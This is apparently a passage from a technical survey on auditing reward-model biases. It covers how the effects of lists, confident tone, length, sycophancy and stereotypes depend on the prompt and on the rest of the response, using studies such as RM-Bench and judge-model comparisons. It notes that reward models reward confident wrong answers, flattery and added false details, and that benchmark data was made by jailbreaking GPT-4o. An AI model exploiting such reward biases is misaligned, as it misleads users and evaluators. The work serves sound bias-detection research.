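Suppose that conciseness runs from 0 to 10, that the best level is 8 for summaries and 4 for creative writing, and that both values of $\beta$ are −0.1. Increasing conciseness from 5 to 7 raises a summary's reward from −0.9 to −0.1 and lowers a short story's reward from −0.1 to −0.9. These changes of 0.8 cancel, so the average effect on an equal mix of the two tasks is zero. A reward model that averaged the two curves would give its highest reward to a conciseness of 6, which is too wordy for a summary and too terse for a story.

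The gain also depends on the starting point. Raising a summary's conciseness further, from 8 to 10, would lower its reward by 0.4, so the effect depends on the rest of the response even within one task.

Some reward models include such interactions by design. As Ghazaryan and Dönmez describe, ArmoRM scores a response on 19 separate objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a gating network that reads the prompt decides how to combine them. If $r_k$ is the score on objective $k$ and $g_k(x)$ is its weight on prompt $x$, the effect of an attribute is

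$$\tau_i = \sum_k g_k(x_i)\,\big[r_k(x_i,y_i(1)) - r_k(x_i,y_i(0))\big]$$

Even if an attribute changes the 19 scores by the same amounts on every prompt, its effect on the reward changes with the weights. Most reward models take the prompt and the response as one text, without a separate gate, and can learn interactions of any form if the training data contains enough information about them.

### What observed comparisons can teach

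To learn how conciseness affects reward on each task, a reward model must be trained on both concise and wordy answers to that task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this condition latent positivity. It requires every combination of prompt features and response features to have some chance of appearing in the data. In practice, some combinations are rare. Complete answers, for example, tend to be long, so few are also succinct.

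Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when two features of a response are hard to tell apart. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of language model responses rated for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined a reward that weighted truthfulness by one quarter and instruction-following by three quarters, and used it to choose the winner of each pair of responses. They then drew training sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in the correlation between one response's advantage in truthfulness and its advantage in instruction-following. The reward models were trained on the texts and the winners, but not the ratings.

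The table shows their accuracy on new pairs that resembled the training data and on new pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The second column is the share of such conflicting pairs expected in the training data if the advantages followed a normal distribution, or $\tfrac12-\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$ for a correlation of $\rho$.

| Correlation in training | Conflicting training pairs | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
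|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points on conflicting pairs but barely changed on similar pairs, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. This drop is better evidence of the problem than the gap between the last two columns, because conflicting pairs were harder even for the model trained without any correlation. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation between the two ratings is 0.63, close to the value in the third row of the table.

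This was an easier task than learning an interaction, since the two weights were the same for every prompt. An interaction has to be learned from the variation within each type of prompt. Suppose how-to requests make up 10% of the comparisons in which exactly one response has a list. If the noise is similar everywhere, the standard error of the difference between the list's effect on how-to requests and its effect on other prompts is

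$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.1}+\frac{1}{0.9}} \approx 3.3$$

times the standard error of the average effect. Comparisons in which both responses have a list don't help, and on how-to requests there may be many of them. A reward model is therefore likely to learn an attribute's average effect long before it learns the exceptions. For uncommon types of prompt, it may simply carry over what it learned from the common ones.

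In observed data, an effect that seems to depend on the prompt can also come from differences between the people writing the prompts. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and also like answers full of technical terms. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward jargon on specialised medical questions. A patient who asks such a question would then get an answer suited to a doctor.

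Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this kind of confounding with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people judged answers to some prompts for helpfulness and answers to others for harmlessness. An extended version adds synthetic labels, so every pair of answers has a winner under both criteria. They varied how often the type of prompt matched the criterion. When the two always matched, as in the original dataset, none of their three model designs reached 55% accuracy on pairs where they didn't match, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as mismatched examples became more common. No model can learn from fully matched data whether a cautious answer won because of the prompt or because of the labeller's criterion.

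### The excess effect

None of this makes variation between prompts a fault in itself. A reward model that gave lists the same value in a recipe and in a letter of condolence would be a poor guide to quality. An auditor needs to know how far the reward model's effect on a group of prompts departs from the effect the attribute ought to have there. If $\tau^{\text{ref}}(v)$ is the reference effect for group $v$, the excess effect is

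$$\text{excess}(v) = \tau(v) - \tau^{\text{ref}}(v)$$

The two terms must be on the same scale. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if $p$ is the probability that readers choose the version with the attribute, the reference effect is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ reward points. The next table combines the measured effects of lists on Skywork-V2-8B with invented figures for readers.

| | Effect on reward | Readers who prefer the list | Reference effect | Excess effect |
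|---|---|---|---|---|
| How-to prompts | +2.30 | 85% | +1.73 | +0.57 |
| Mixed prompts | +0.02 | 40% | −0.41 | +0.43 |

With these readers, the reward model would overvalue lists by a similar amount on both sets, although one effect is large and the other almost zero. An effect of zero can be wrong, because readers may dislike the attribute. But if 91% of readers preferred the list on how-to prompts, the effect of 2.30 would be about right.

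The conversion to reward points assumes that readers are about equally likely to prefer the list on every prompt in the group. If they instead almost always prefer it on 85% of the prompts and almost never on the rest, it is safer to convert each individual effect to a win probability, average the probabilities, and subtract the share of comparisons in which readers preferred the list.

Readers should also see the same rewritten pairs that the reward model scored. If the rewriter adds a missing step along with a list, readers will like the extra step too, so the error inflates both the reference effect and the measured effect on reward. Subtracting one effect from the other removes the error to the extent that the step inflates both equally.

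Wang and colleagues use a simpler test. They count an attribute as a bias if it raises the reward on average but a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the version with the attribute less than half the time. For example, triple spacing on political questions raised the reward by over a point, and the judge chose it in only 2% of comparisons. On questions about made-up events, adding specific false details raised the reward by 2.52 points, and the judge chose those answers only 16% of the time. Because the test considers only the signs of the effects, it misses any attribute that should raise the reward but raises it too much, which may well be true of lists on how-to prompts. It also misses the phrase "Hope this helps!" at the end of a Python answer, which raised the reward by 0.9 points. The judge chose answers with the phrase exactly 50% of the time, so the reference effect is about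 zero and nearly all of the increase is excess.

### Human readers as the reference

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models with human readers on five features: length, structure such as lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 rewritten pairs and used the majority. They tested four reward models trained on the same Skywork data, and three models as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

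The reward models preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time. Human readers chose those responses about as often, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, so by these readers' standard the strong preference for structure was mostly justified. The models did worse on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs.

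Similar overall rates can hide disagreement on individual pairs, as they did for sycophancy. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as human readers, who chose it about half the time. But the models disagreed with the majority of readers on about 40% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from two independent coin tosses. They chose flattery that most readers rejected on roughly a fifth of the pairs and rejected flattery that most readers chose on roughly another fifth, so these errors largely cancelled in the average.

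Each of these results also comes from a particular kind of prompt. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested structure, jargon and length on general questions from Chatbot Arena, sycophancy on questions in which the user expresses an opinion, and vagueness on research questions about language processing. They chose research questions because vagueness is clearly a flaw in the answers. It might be less of a flaw in a message of sympathy.

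Treating an attribute as a fault without checking readers' preferences can increase a reward model's disagreement with readers. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on examples in which the response with an added feature was always the rejected one. This reduced disagreement with readers by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure, where the models' original preference was already about right. This suggests that corrections should differ between attributes, and perhaps between prompts.

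Existing preference data is a poor substitute for human judgments of rewritten pairs. In a sample of the Skywork training data, annotators chose the structured response in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response was structured, well below the rate for rewritten pairs. The responses in the training data also differed in many other ways, so this figure is confounded. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that such gaps also arise because readers notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two texts. If so, rewritten pairs could exaggerate how much readers care about the feature in ordinary use.

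The main limit on human judgments is their number. With 100 pairs, a preference rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If those pairs are split evenly over ten types of prompt, the margin for each type is about 31 points, which is too wide to be of much use. Auditors therefore usually use judge models to measure conditional effects.

### When the judge is biased too

The obvious objection is that a judge model may have biases of its own, and that these may also depend on the prompt. Let $\epsilon(v)$ be the judge's error in group $v$, so that its estimate of the reference effect is $\tau^{\text{ref}}(v)+\epsilon(v)$. The measured excess is then

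$$\tau(v) - \big[\tau^{\text{ref}}(v)+\epsilon(v)\big] = \text{excess}(v) - \epsilon(v)$$

If the reward model and the judge overvalue an attribute by the same amount on the same prompts, the measured excess is zero. This is a realistic risk because developers train both kinds of model on similar text and similar human preferences.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' results on sycophancy show how large the error can be. On prompts that expressed an opinion, the three judge models chose the flattering response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while human readers chose it in about 50%. If one of these judges had been the reference, a reward model that chose flattery 80% of the time would have passed the audit, and one that matched human readers would have appeared to undervalue flattery.

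Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little in their study, because the biases they found are plainly undesirable. That is surely right for triple spacing, but their results for other attributes are less reassuring. One attribute, tested on requests for help with unethical behaviour, was a description of the mistakes that get people caught. The judge chose the version with this description in 57% of comparisons when Claude Haiku 4.5 had written it, but in only 23% when GPT-5 mini had and 21% when Grok 4.1 Fast had. Across the 17 attributes, Haiku's rewrites had the highest win rate 11 times, compared with the five or six expected by chance. Haiku may make gentler edits than the other two, but the judge was also a Claude model, so it may have favoured a style it shares with Haiku.

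Using several judges helps somewhat. Demir and colleagues had three models from different developers rate each response from 0 to 4 and took the median. All three gave the same score in 65% to 81% of cases, depending on the type of prompt and the rating criteria. But on prompts where demographics should not matter, most scores were near the top of the scale, so much of this agreement would have occurred by chance. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was only 0.26 to 0.39. Averaging over many responses reduces this random disagreement, but it cannot remove a bias that all the judges share.

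A small number of human judgments can correct for a shared bias if the auditor collects them separately for each group of prompts. Suppose a judge chooses the flattering answer on 80% of 1,000 opinion prompts. On a random 100 of these, readers choose it 50% of the time and the judge 78%. The judge's rate is about 28 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 prompts is 52%. This correction applies only to opinion prompts, because the same judge may be accurate, or wrong in the other direction, on requests for a how-to guide.

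Human judgments don't settle every case, since people can disagree about what a prompt ought to change. Demir and colleagues labeled 2,582 pairs of prompts by whether a demographic detail should change the answer. In 1,737 pairs, they judged that it should make no difference, so the reference effect is zero and any own-prompt bonus is excess. In another 379, such as a request for notable female or male filmmakers, a correct answer has to change with the prompt. For the remaining 466, such as advice before a blind date, they accepted both a tailored and a neutral answer. The reference effect for these prompts is a range, and an effect is excessive only if it lies outside that range. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels rest on contestable value judgments.

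## Effects that depend on the rest of the response

A language model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra" or "Sydney", either plainly or after "I'm not entirely sure". A good reward model would score the confident version higher than the hedged one if the answer is Canberra, and lower if it is Sydney. The prompt is the same in both cases, so the effect of tone must depend on the rest of the response.

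### Four versions of one response

Let $R(a,b)$ be the reward of a version of the response, where $a=1$ if the tone is confident and $b=1$ if the answer is correct. Here are invented scores for the four versions.

| | Canberra (right) | Sydney (wrong) | Effect of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.0 | 1.0 | +3.0 |
| Hedged | 2.5 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Effect of confidence | +1.5 | +0.5 | |

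The interaction of the two attributes is

$$I = R(1,1) - R(1,0) - R(0,1) + R(0,0) = 4.0 - 1.0 - 2.5 + 0.5 = 1.0$$

The interaction is the effect of confidence when the answer is right minus its effect when the answer is wrong (1.5 − 0.5). Equivalently, it is the effect of being right when the answer is confident minus that effect when the answer is hedged (3.0 − 2.0). The prompt's arbitrary constant cancels, as it does in a single effect. The interaction is zero if the two attributes contribute separate terms to the reward, as RATE assumes for features that the rewriter changes.

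*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, on questions a reward model is able to judge, it should rank plain right answers first, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers. Under this ranking, confidence raises the reward for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, so the interaction between confidence and correctness is positive. However, a positive interaction doesn't guarantee this ranking. In the table, the interaction is positive, but confidence still raises the reward for a wrong answer by half a point. An auditor should therefore report the effect of confidence in right and wrong answers separately, as well as the interaction.

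An auditor could also sort existing responses into right and wrong and measure the effect of confidence in each group. Both conditional effects are valid, but wrong answers may also be longer or come from harder questions. Only the four versions of a single response show how the effect of confidence changes when only correctness changes.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on four sets of questions, scoring each answer in a direct form ("The answer is…") and a hedged form ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…"). The table shows how often the direct form scored higher on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers. It splits right answers by whether the reward model ranked them first.

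| Reward model | Wrong answers | Right answers, ranked first | Right answers, not ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 91.7% | 98.8% | 87.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 76.1% | 95.0% | 78.9% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 94.0% | 97.5% | 82.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 37.4% | 84.6% | 23.5% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 68.8% | 71.1% | 55.0% |

Four of the five models preferred the direct form even when the answer was wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B was the exception on this set, but on the other three sets it preferred direct wrong answers in 72% to 94% of comparisons.

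These win rates show the direction of each effect but not its size. On a set of school maths questions, Skywork-V2-Llama-8B scored the direct form higher at least 99% of the time for both right and wrong answers, but confidence could still have raised the reward far more for one than for the other.

In the last two columns, hedging seems to lower the score less when the reward model fails to rank the right answer first. But part of that gap comes from how the comparison is made. The direct right answer's score determines which column a question belongs to, and it is also the score compared with the hedged form's. If some quirk of wording raises that score, the right answer is more likely both to rank first and to beat its hedged form, so the gap would appear even if hedging lowered the score equally on every question.

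A second test by Fein and colleagues avoids this problem by leaving the plain answer's score out of the comparison. They appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each right answer, recorded which version scored highest, and correlated that level with whether the model had ranked the right answer first. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Qwen models, and zero for DeBERTa. The better reward models do seem to score stated confidence higher on questions where they rank the right answer first, but the correlation is modest.

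It is not strong enough to protect hedged right answers. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. On the school maths questions, Skywork-V2-Llama-8B preferred the hedged right answer only 26.5% of the time. In the notation above, this comparison is

$$R(0,1)-R(1,0) = \big[R(1,1)-R(1,0)\big]-\big[R(1,1)-R(0,1)\big]$$

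The first bracket is how much reward a confident answer gains by being right, and the second is how much a right answer gains by being confident. If the second is larger, the hedged right answer gets a lower reward than the confident wrong one.

The problem may start with the human raters who supply the preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that human raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty and notice fewer factual errors in assertive text. If they miss these errors, correctness affects their choices less when the tone is confident. This lowers the interaction between confidence and correctness in their preferences, whereas the ideal interaction is positive.

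Hedging is a weak sign of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. A reward model that can't check the facts could learn this correlation from its training data and give lower rewards to all hedged answers, including the right ones.

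### Style against substance: RM-Bench

RM-Bench crosses style with correctness on a larger scale. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, collected 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer:

- **Chat (129 prompts).** GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then, through a jailbreak, a version with factual errors. Human annotators checked both.
- **Maths (529) and code (228).** GPT-4o answered each problem several times. The researchers kept one right and one wrong solution, using answer keys and unit tests.
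- **Safety (441).** For 284 harmful requests, the right answer is a refusal. For 157 requests that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the right answer is a helpful reply.

Each answer comes in three styles: a short summary, a detailed version in plain text, and the same detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing three right versions with three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the Easy comparisons the right answer has the richer style, in the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the wrong answer has the richer style.

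Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) built a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, trained it on a common preference dataset from 2024, and reported its accuracy by domain in *Patterning in Practice*. The last column of the table adds the average length of the right answers in RM-Bench, from the summary version to the Markdown version.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
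| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% | 40 to 423 |
| Maths | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% | 319 to 720 |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% | 503 to 664 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 25 to 385 (all safety) |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% | |

In code, the Markdown version is only about a third longer than the summary, but accuracy falls by 44 points from Easy to Hard. The drop is large because the model can barely distinguish working code from broken code (its Normal accuracy is 52.2%), so even a small reward for style decides most comparisons. If correctness had no effect on reward, Easy and Hard accuracies would add up to 100%. They add up to 102% in code and 120% in chat.

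On harmful requests, style hardly affects which response scores higher. Accuracy alone can't show whether this is because richer style adds little reward there or because the refusal leads by too much for any style to overturn.

Stronger models have closed much of the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy. In Liu, Yao and colleagues' 2024 tests, the model with the best overall score scored 46.6% on Hard, below chance. *Patterning in Practice* reports accuracies of 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, and 93.5% on Hard for a version trained on more data. Among the smaller Qwen versions in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Hard accuracy rises from 54.8% with 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% with 8 billion, while Easy accuracy stays at about 90% to 93%.

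*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives domain figures for recent models. Its own model, F/S-RM, takes both answers together and picks the better one, either immediately or after written reasoning. BR-RM is another model that reasons first.

| Model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F/S-RM-Qwen3-8B, at once | 82.7 | 75.7 | 64.9 | 93.1 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 |
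| F/S-RM-Qwen3-8B, after reasoning | 83.9 | 89.4 | 75.8 | 94.5 | 89.5 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-14B | 77.3 | 92.6 | 79.8 | 93.7 | 92.0 | 88.1 | 77.6 |

Reasoning raised F/S-RM's accuracy by 14 points in maths and 11 in code, where a judge can work through a solution, but by only 1 point in chat. Style made little difference to F/S-RM with or without reasoning. BR-RM is just as accurate on Normal comparisons, but its accuracy fell 14 points from Easy to Hard.

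None of these summary figures measures the interaction of style and correctness. Take two styles, with $a=1$ for the richer one. The right answer's lead in an Easy comparison minus its lead in a Hard one is

$$\big[R(1,1)-R(0,0)\big]-\big[R(0,1)-R(1,0)\big] = \big[R(1,1)-R(0,1)\big]+\big[R(1,0)-R(0,0)\big]$$

This is the sum of style's effects in the right and wrong answers. The interaction is the difference between those two effects. An auditor would find it by comparing the right answer's lead when both answers are rich in style with its lead when both are plain. RM-Bench contains the texts needed to separate these leads, but its Normal score averages them.

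A published example has a similar gap in its data. A reward model from 2024 gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". Adding a closing clause to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66, which is much more than the 0.01 lost by changing the word. The correct sentence was not scored with the clause added, so it is unknown whether the clause's effect depends on the sentence being correct.

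Even Normal comparisons don't match styles exactly. In chat, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the detailed right ones, which could lower Normal accuracy for a model that rewards length.

### The effect of more length depends on present length

A graded attribute such as length can interact with itself. If we treat the first 50 extra words and the next 50 as two attributes, the interaction formula becomes $R(L+100)-2R(L+50)+R(L)$, where $L$ is the current length in words. This is zero only if both additions change the reward by the same amount.

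In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from response length alone. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that it was much flatter, and in some cases it fell slightly.

Suppose the reward rises by 0.02 points per token up to 100 tokens and stays level after that. Adding 50 tokens then raises the reward by 1.0 point for a 50-token answer, 0.4 for an 80-token answer and nothing for a 150-token answer. A single figure for the effect of adding 50 tokens would therefore mostly reflect how long the answers in the evaluation set were.

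Subtracting a single slope also fails to remove the bias. Between 50 and 300 tokens, the reward in this example rises from 1.0 to 2.0, an average of 0.004 per token. After subtracting 0.004 points per token, padding an answer from 50 to 100 tokens still gains 0.8 points, while extending it from 100 to 300 loses 0.8. The corrected reward is the same at 50 and 300 tokens, but it favours moving every answer towards 100 tokens.

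In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the uncorrected reward model was 24 points more accurate when the preferred response was the longer one. A fixed penalty per token reduced this gap to 21 points, and the fitted curve reduced it to 8. The result also depends on the size of the penalty, so a different fixed penalty per token might have reduced the gap further.

The fitted curve compares different responses to different prompts, so it doesn't show the causal effect of length. Very short answers, for example, may score badly because they are unhelpful rather than because they are short. The curve also has a shape but no scale in reward points, because the network's training objective was a correlation, which doesn't change when the curve is stretched. To find the causal curve, an auditor would have to rewrite the same response at several lengths.

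Fein and colleagues expanded correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477, then compared both versions with wrong solutions of about 184 words. The older DeBERTa model picked the correct solution 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. For the four newer models, expansion lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 25 percentage points.

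For Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, expansion lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 67.7%, although on RM-Bench the same model does better when the right answer has the richer style. These results are compatible because the maths solutions started well past 100 tokens, whereas many RM-Bench summaries are shorter than that, and RM-Bench's richest style adds formatting as well as length. Fein and colleagues had no verbose wrong solutions, so their data can't show whether extra length lowers the reward for a wrong solution as much as for a right one.

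### What conjoint experiments teach about averages

Political scientists met the same problem in conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two invented profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes the researcher has drawn at random. They usually report the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over the joint distribution of those other attributes. The effect therefore depends on how common the other attributes are. Political scientists also dispute what it implies about a majority of voters.

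De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reanalysed an experiment in which 1,583 Americans each judged ten pairs of candidates. For candidates for Congress, being a woman had an average effect near zero (−0.09 percentage points). But the experiment had drawn each attribute's values with equal probability, so two-thirds of its Republican candidates were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of the 296 Republicans actually in Congress. When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the profiles to resemble real members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats.

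With only one other attribute $B$, their general formula reduces to

$$\bar\tau_{\text{new}}-\bar\tau_{\text{old}} = \big[\tau(B=1)-\tau(B=0)\big]\times\big[P_{\text{new}}(B=1)-P_{\text{old}}(B=1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the average interaction, and the second is the change in how common $B$ is. If either is zero, the average effect stays the same. *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023), a study of voters, uses the average interaction to compare the effect of income level for well-known candidates with its effect for obscure ones.

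An attribute's average effect depends on the language model that writes the responses, which plays the role of the profile distribution. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a confident tone in a right answer and subtracts 1 point for it in a wrong one, so the interaction is 2. The rates reported in *Wrong with Confidence* imply that about 44% of the answers were wrong. Across all of those answers, right and wrong, the average effect of confidence would be +0.11. If the language model were wrong only 10% of the time, the average effect would be +0.80 with the same reward model.

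The average effect of confidence on reward can change sign within one model's responses. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64% of the hedged answers were wrong, so making them all confident would lower the reward by 0.28 on average. Among the unhedged answers, confidence raises the reward by an average of 0.20.

An effect measured before training may therefore not hold during training, even though the reward model stays the same. If the policy makes fewer mistakes, the average effect of confidence rises. If it learns to write 150-token answers instead of 50-token ones, the benefit of extra length in the earlier example disappears. An auditor should repeat the measurement on the policy's new responses or reweight the old ones to match them.

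Benchmark results also depend on which responses are compared. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) tested Skywork-V2-Qwen-1.7B on two sets of pairs in which style and preference conflict. The model scored 60.0% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons but 22.9% on pairs drawn from votes by chatbot users. The two tests also differ in how they decide which answer is better, so the difference in responses may explain only part of the gap.

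### The cost of rewriting every combination

Rewriting a response to cover every combination of $k$ attributes produces $2^k$ versions. If no interaction involves more than two attributes, the only versions needed are one with none of the attributes, one with each attribute alone, and one with each pair.

| Attributes | Every combination | None, each alone and each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
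| 5 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 154 |

Reber and colleagues paid about 0.12 cents to rewrite a film review. At that price, every combination of 17 attributes would cost about $157 for a single response, while the smaller set would cost 18 cents.

The smaller set measures each interaction only in responses that lack the other 15 attributes. Conjoint experiments avoid this limitation by drawing combinations at random. The candidate experiment had 13 attributes and almost 10 million possible profiles, but its participants saw at most 31,660 of them. An auditor could likewise give each response a few random combinations of attributes, then use a regression across all responses to estimate the effects and pairwise interactions.

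Even when attributes are combined at random, each should appear as often as it does in practice. If no three attributes interact, the average effect of one attribute depends only on how common each of the others is, not on which of them occur together. De la Cuesta and colleagues use this to design an experiment that draws each attribute independently at its real-world frequency, and they provide a test of the assumption. An auditor could count how often the policy produces each attribute and draw attributes at those frequencies.

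Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects. Estimating a single effect takes two versions of a response, while estimating an interaction takes four. If rewriting adds 0.5 points of noise to each version's score, the error is about 0.7 points for a single effect and 1.0 for an interaction. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a single effect therefore takes twice as many responses with twice as many versions of each, or four times as many scored texts.

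Some combinations of attributes are impossible, such as a one-sentence answer that contains a list with headings. RM-Bench also has no summaries with Markdown, so it can't be used to estimate how length and formatting interact. Conjoint researchers often exclude impossible profiles, such as doctors without a college degree. The effect of a degree is then undefined for doctors, although a regression may still produce a number by extrapolating from other professions. An auditor who excludes one-sentence answers with lists should likewise report the effect of a list only for longer answers.

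Other combinations are possible but unnatural. If a rewriter is asked to add a confident tone to an answer that admits the evidence is mixed, it may drop the admission or write a text that contradicts itself. If it drops the admission, the four versions no longer differ in only two attributes. If the text contradicts itself, the score may reflect the contradiction more than either attribute. Both problems can look like an interaction, so auditors need to check every version for both attributes and for coherence before calculating the interaction.

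## How an average hides opposite or concentrated effects

An average effect can mislead because opposite effects cancel or because a large effect occurs only on a rare type of prompt. The average can also change in size or sign when only the mix of prompts has changed.

### Opposite effects that cancel

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a clear case of cancellation when they tested reward models for stereotypes. They used the StereoSet dataset, which pairs short contexts with possible next sentences. One context introduces a Hispanic professor. The stereotypical continuation says he came to the country illegally, and the anti-stereotypical one says he is a legal citizen. If a reward model scores the anti-stereotypical sentence higher in a share $p$ of the pairs, its log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Zero means an even split, and a negative value means the model favours the stereotype in most pairs.

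For Skywork-8B, a 2024 predecessor of Skywork-V2-8B, the overall log-odds were −0.037, but the results for the four types of stereotype in the dataset were very different.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Share won by the anti-stereotype | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36.4% | 88 |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42.2% | 349 |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57.2% | 558 |
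| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60.3% | 47 |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49.1% | 1,042 |

To get the overall share, we convert each log-odds to a share, multiply it by the number of pairs in that group, and add up the wins. The anti-stereotype won 1,042 of 2,123 pairs, or 49.1%, which gives log-odds of $\ln(1042/1081) = -0.037$. Averaging the four log-odds, weighted by the number of pairs, gives nearly the same result, −0.038, but only because all four shares are fairly close to 50%. For two groups of equal size with shares of 50% and 99%, the average log-odds would be 2.30, while the log-odds of the combined share would be 1.07.

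The differences between the types are larger than chance would produce. The confidence intervals for gender, profession and race exclude zero, and only the one for religion, which is based on 78 pairs, includes it.

These comparisons use pairs of ready-made sentences rather than two rewrites of one response, so the sentences in a pair can differ in more than the stereotype. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that adjusting for length changed the log-odds very little, but they didn't check how natural or specific the sentences were. The log-odds are also based on the number of wins, not their size, so they can't be converted into an effect in reward points.

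To test whether the even split could come from a model ignoring the context, Ghazaryan and Dönmez replaced the anti-stereotypical sentence with an irrelevant one. Four of the five models they studied closely, including Skywork-8B, preferred the stereotypical but coherent sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs. The exception, InternLM2-7B, had the strongest overall preference for anti-stereotypes (+0.373), but it also ranked the irrelevant sentence above the stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. A high score for avoiding stereotypes can therefore come partly from a preference for sentences that don't fit the context.

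The opposing effects cancelled most completely in Skywork-8B. ArmoRM-8B, INF-ORM-70B and Eurus-RM-7B had overall log-odds of −0.173, −0.101 and −0.213, with confidence intervals entirely below zero, which indicates a mild preference for stereotypes. But these averages don't show that the preference is for stereotypes about gender and profession, not race or religion.

The same split appears in a larger group of 16 dedicated reward models. Twelve significantly preferred gender stereotypes, twelve significantly preferred occupational ones, and none significantly preferred the anti-stereotype for either. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven the anti-stereotype. The latter seven ranked highest among the 13 models with a score on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduces racial and religious stereotypes but not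 those about gender and work. That is plausible, but the model families differ in many other ways, and the link between benchmark rank and preferences on race disappears within a family.

The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. The main test gave the models only the context. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text, 13% to 23% of individual decisions changed. The overall log-odds moved from −0.173 to +0.025 for ArmoRM-8B and from +0.373 to −0.220 for InternLM2-7B. The log-odds for gender, profession and race kept their signs wherever they differed from zero, so the conditional results were more stable than the average in this test.

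Splitting an average can also expose a fault in the test. On ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments, the five models were right about 70% to 75% of the time overall. They were right over 92% of the time on questions about character traits, but only 42% to 56% of the time on questions about which situation is more pleasant. At least part of this gap came from the prompt rather than the models' moral understanding. The prompt for the pleasantness questions asked a yes-or-no question and then presented the situation as the answer. With a prompt that asked for a pleasant situation, accuracy on the standard questions rose from 42–59% to 69–79%.

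### Pronouns and occupations

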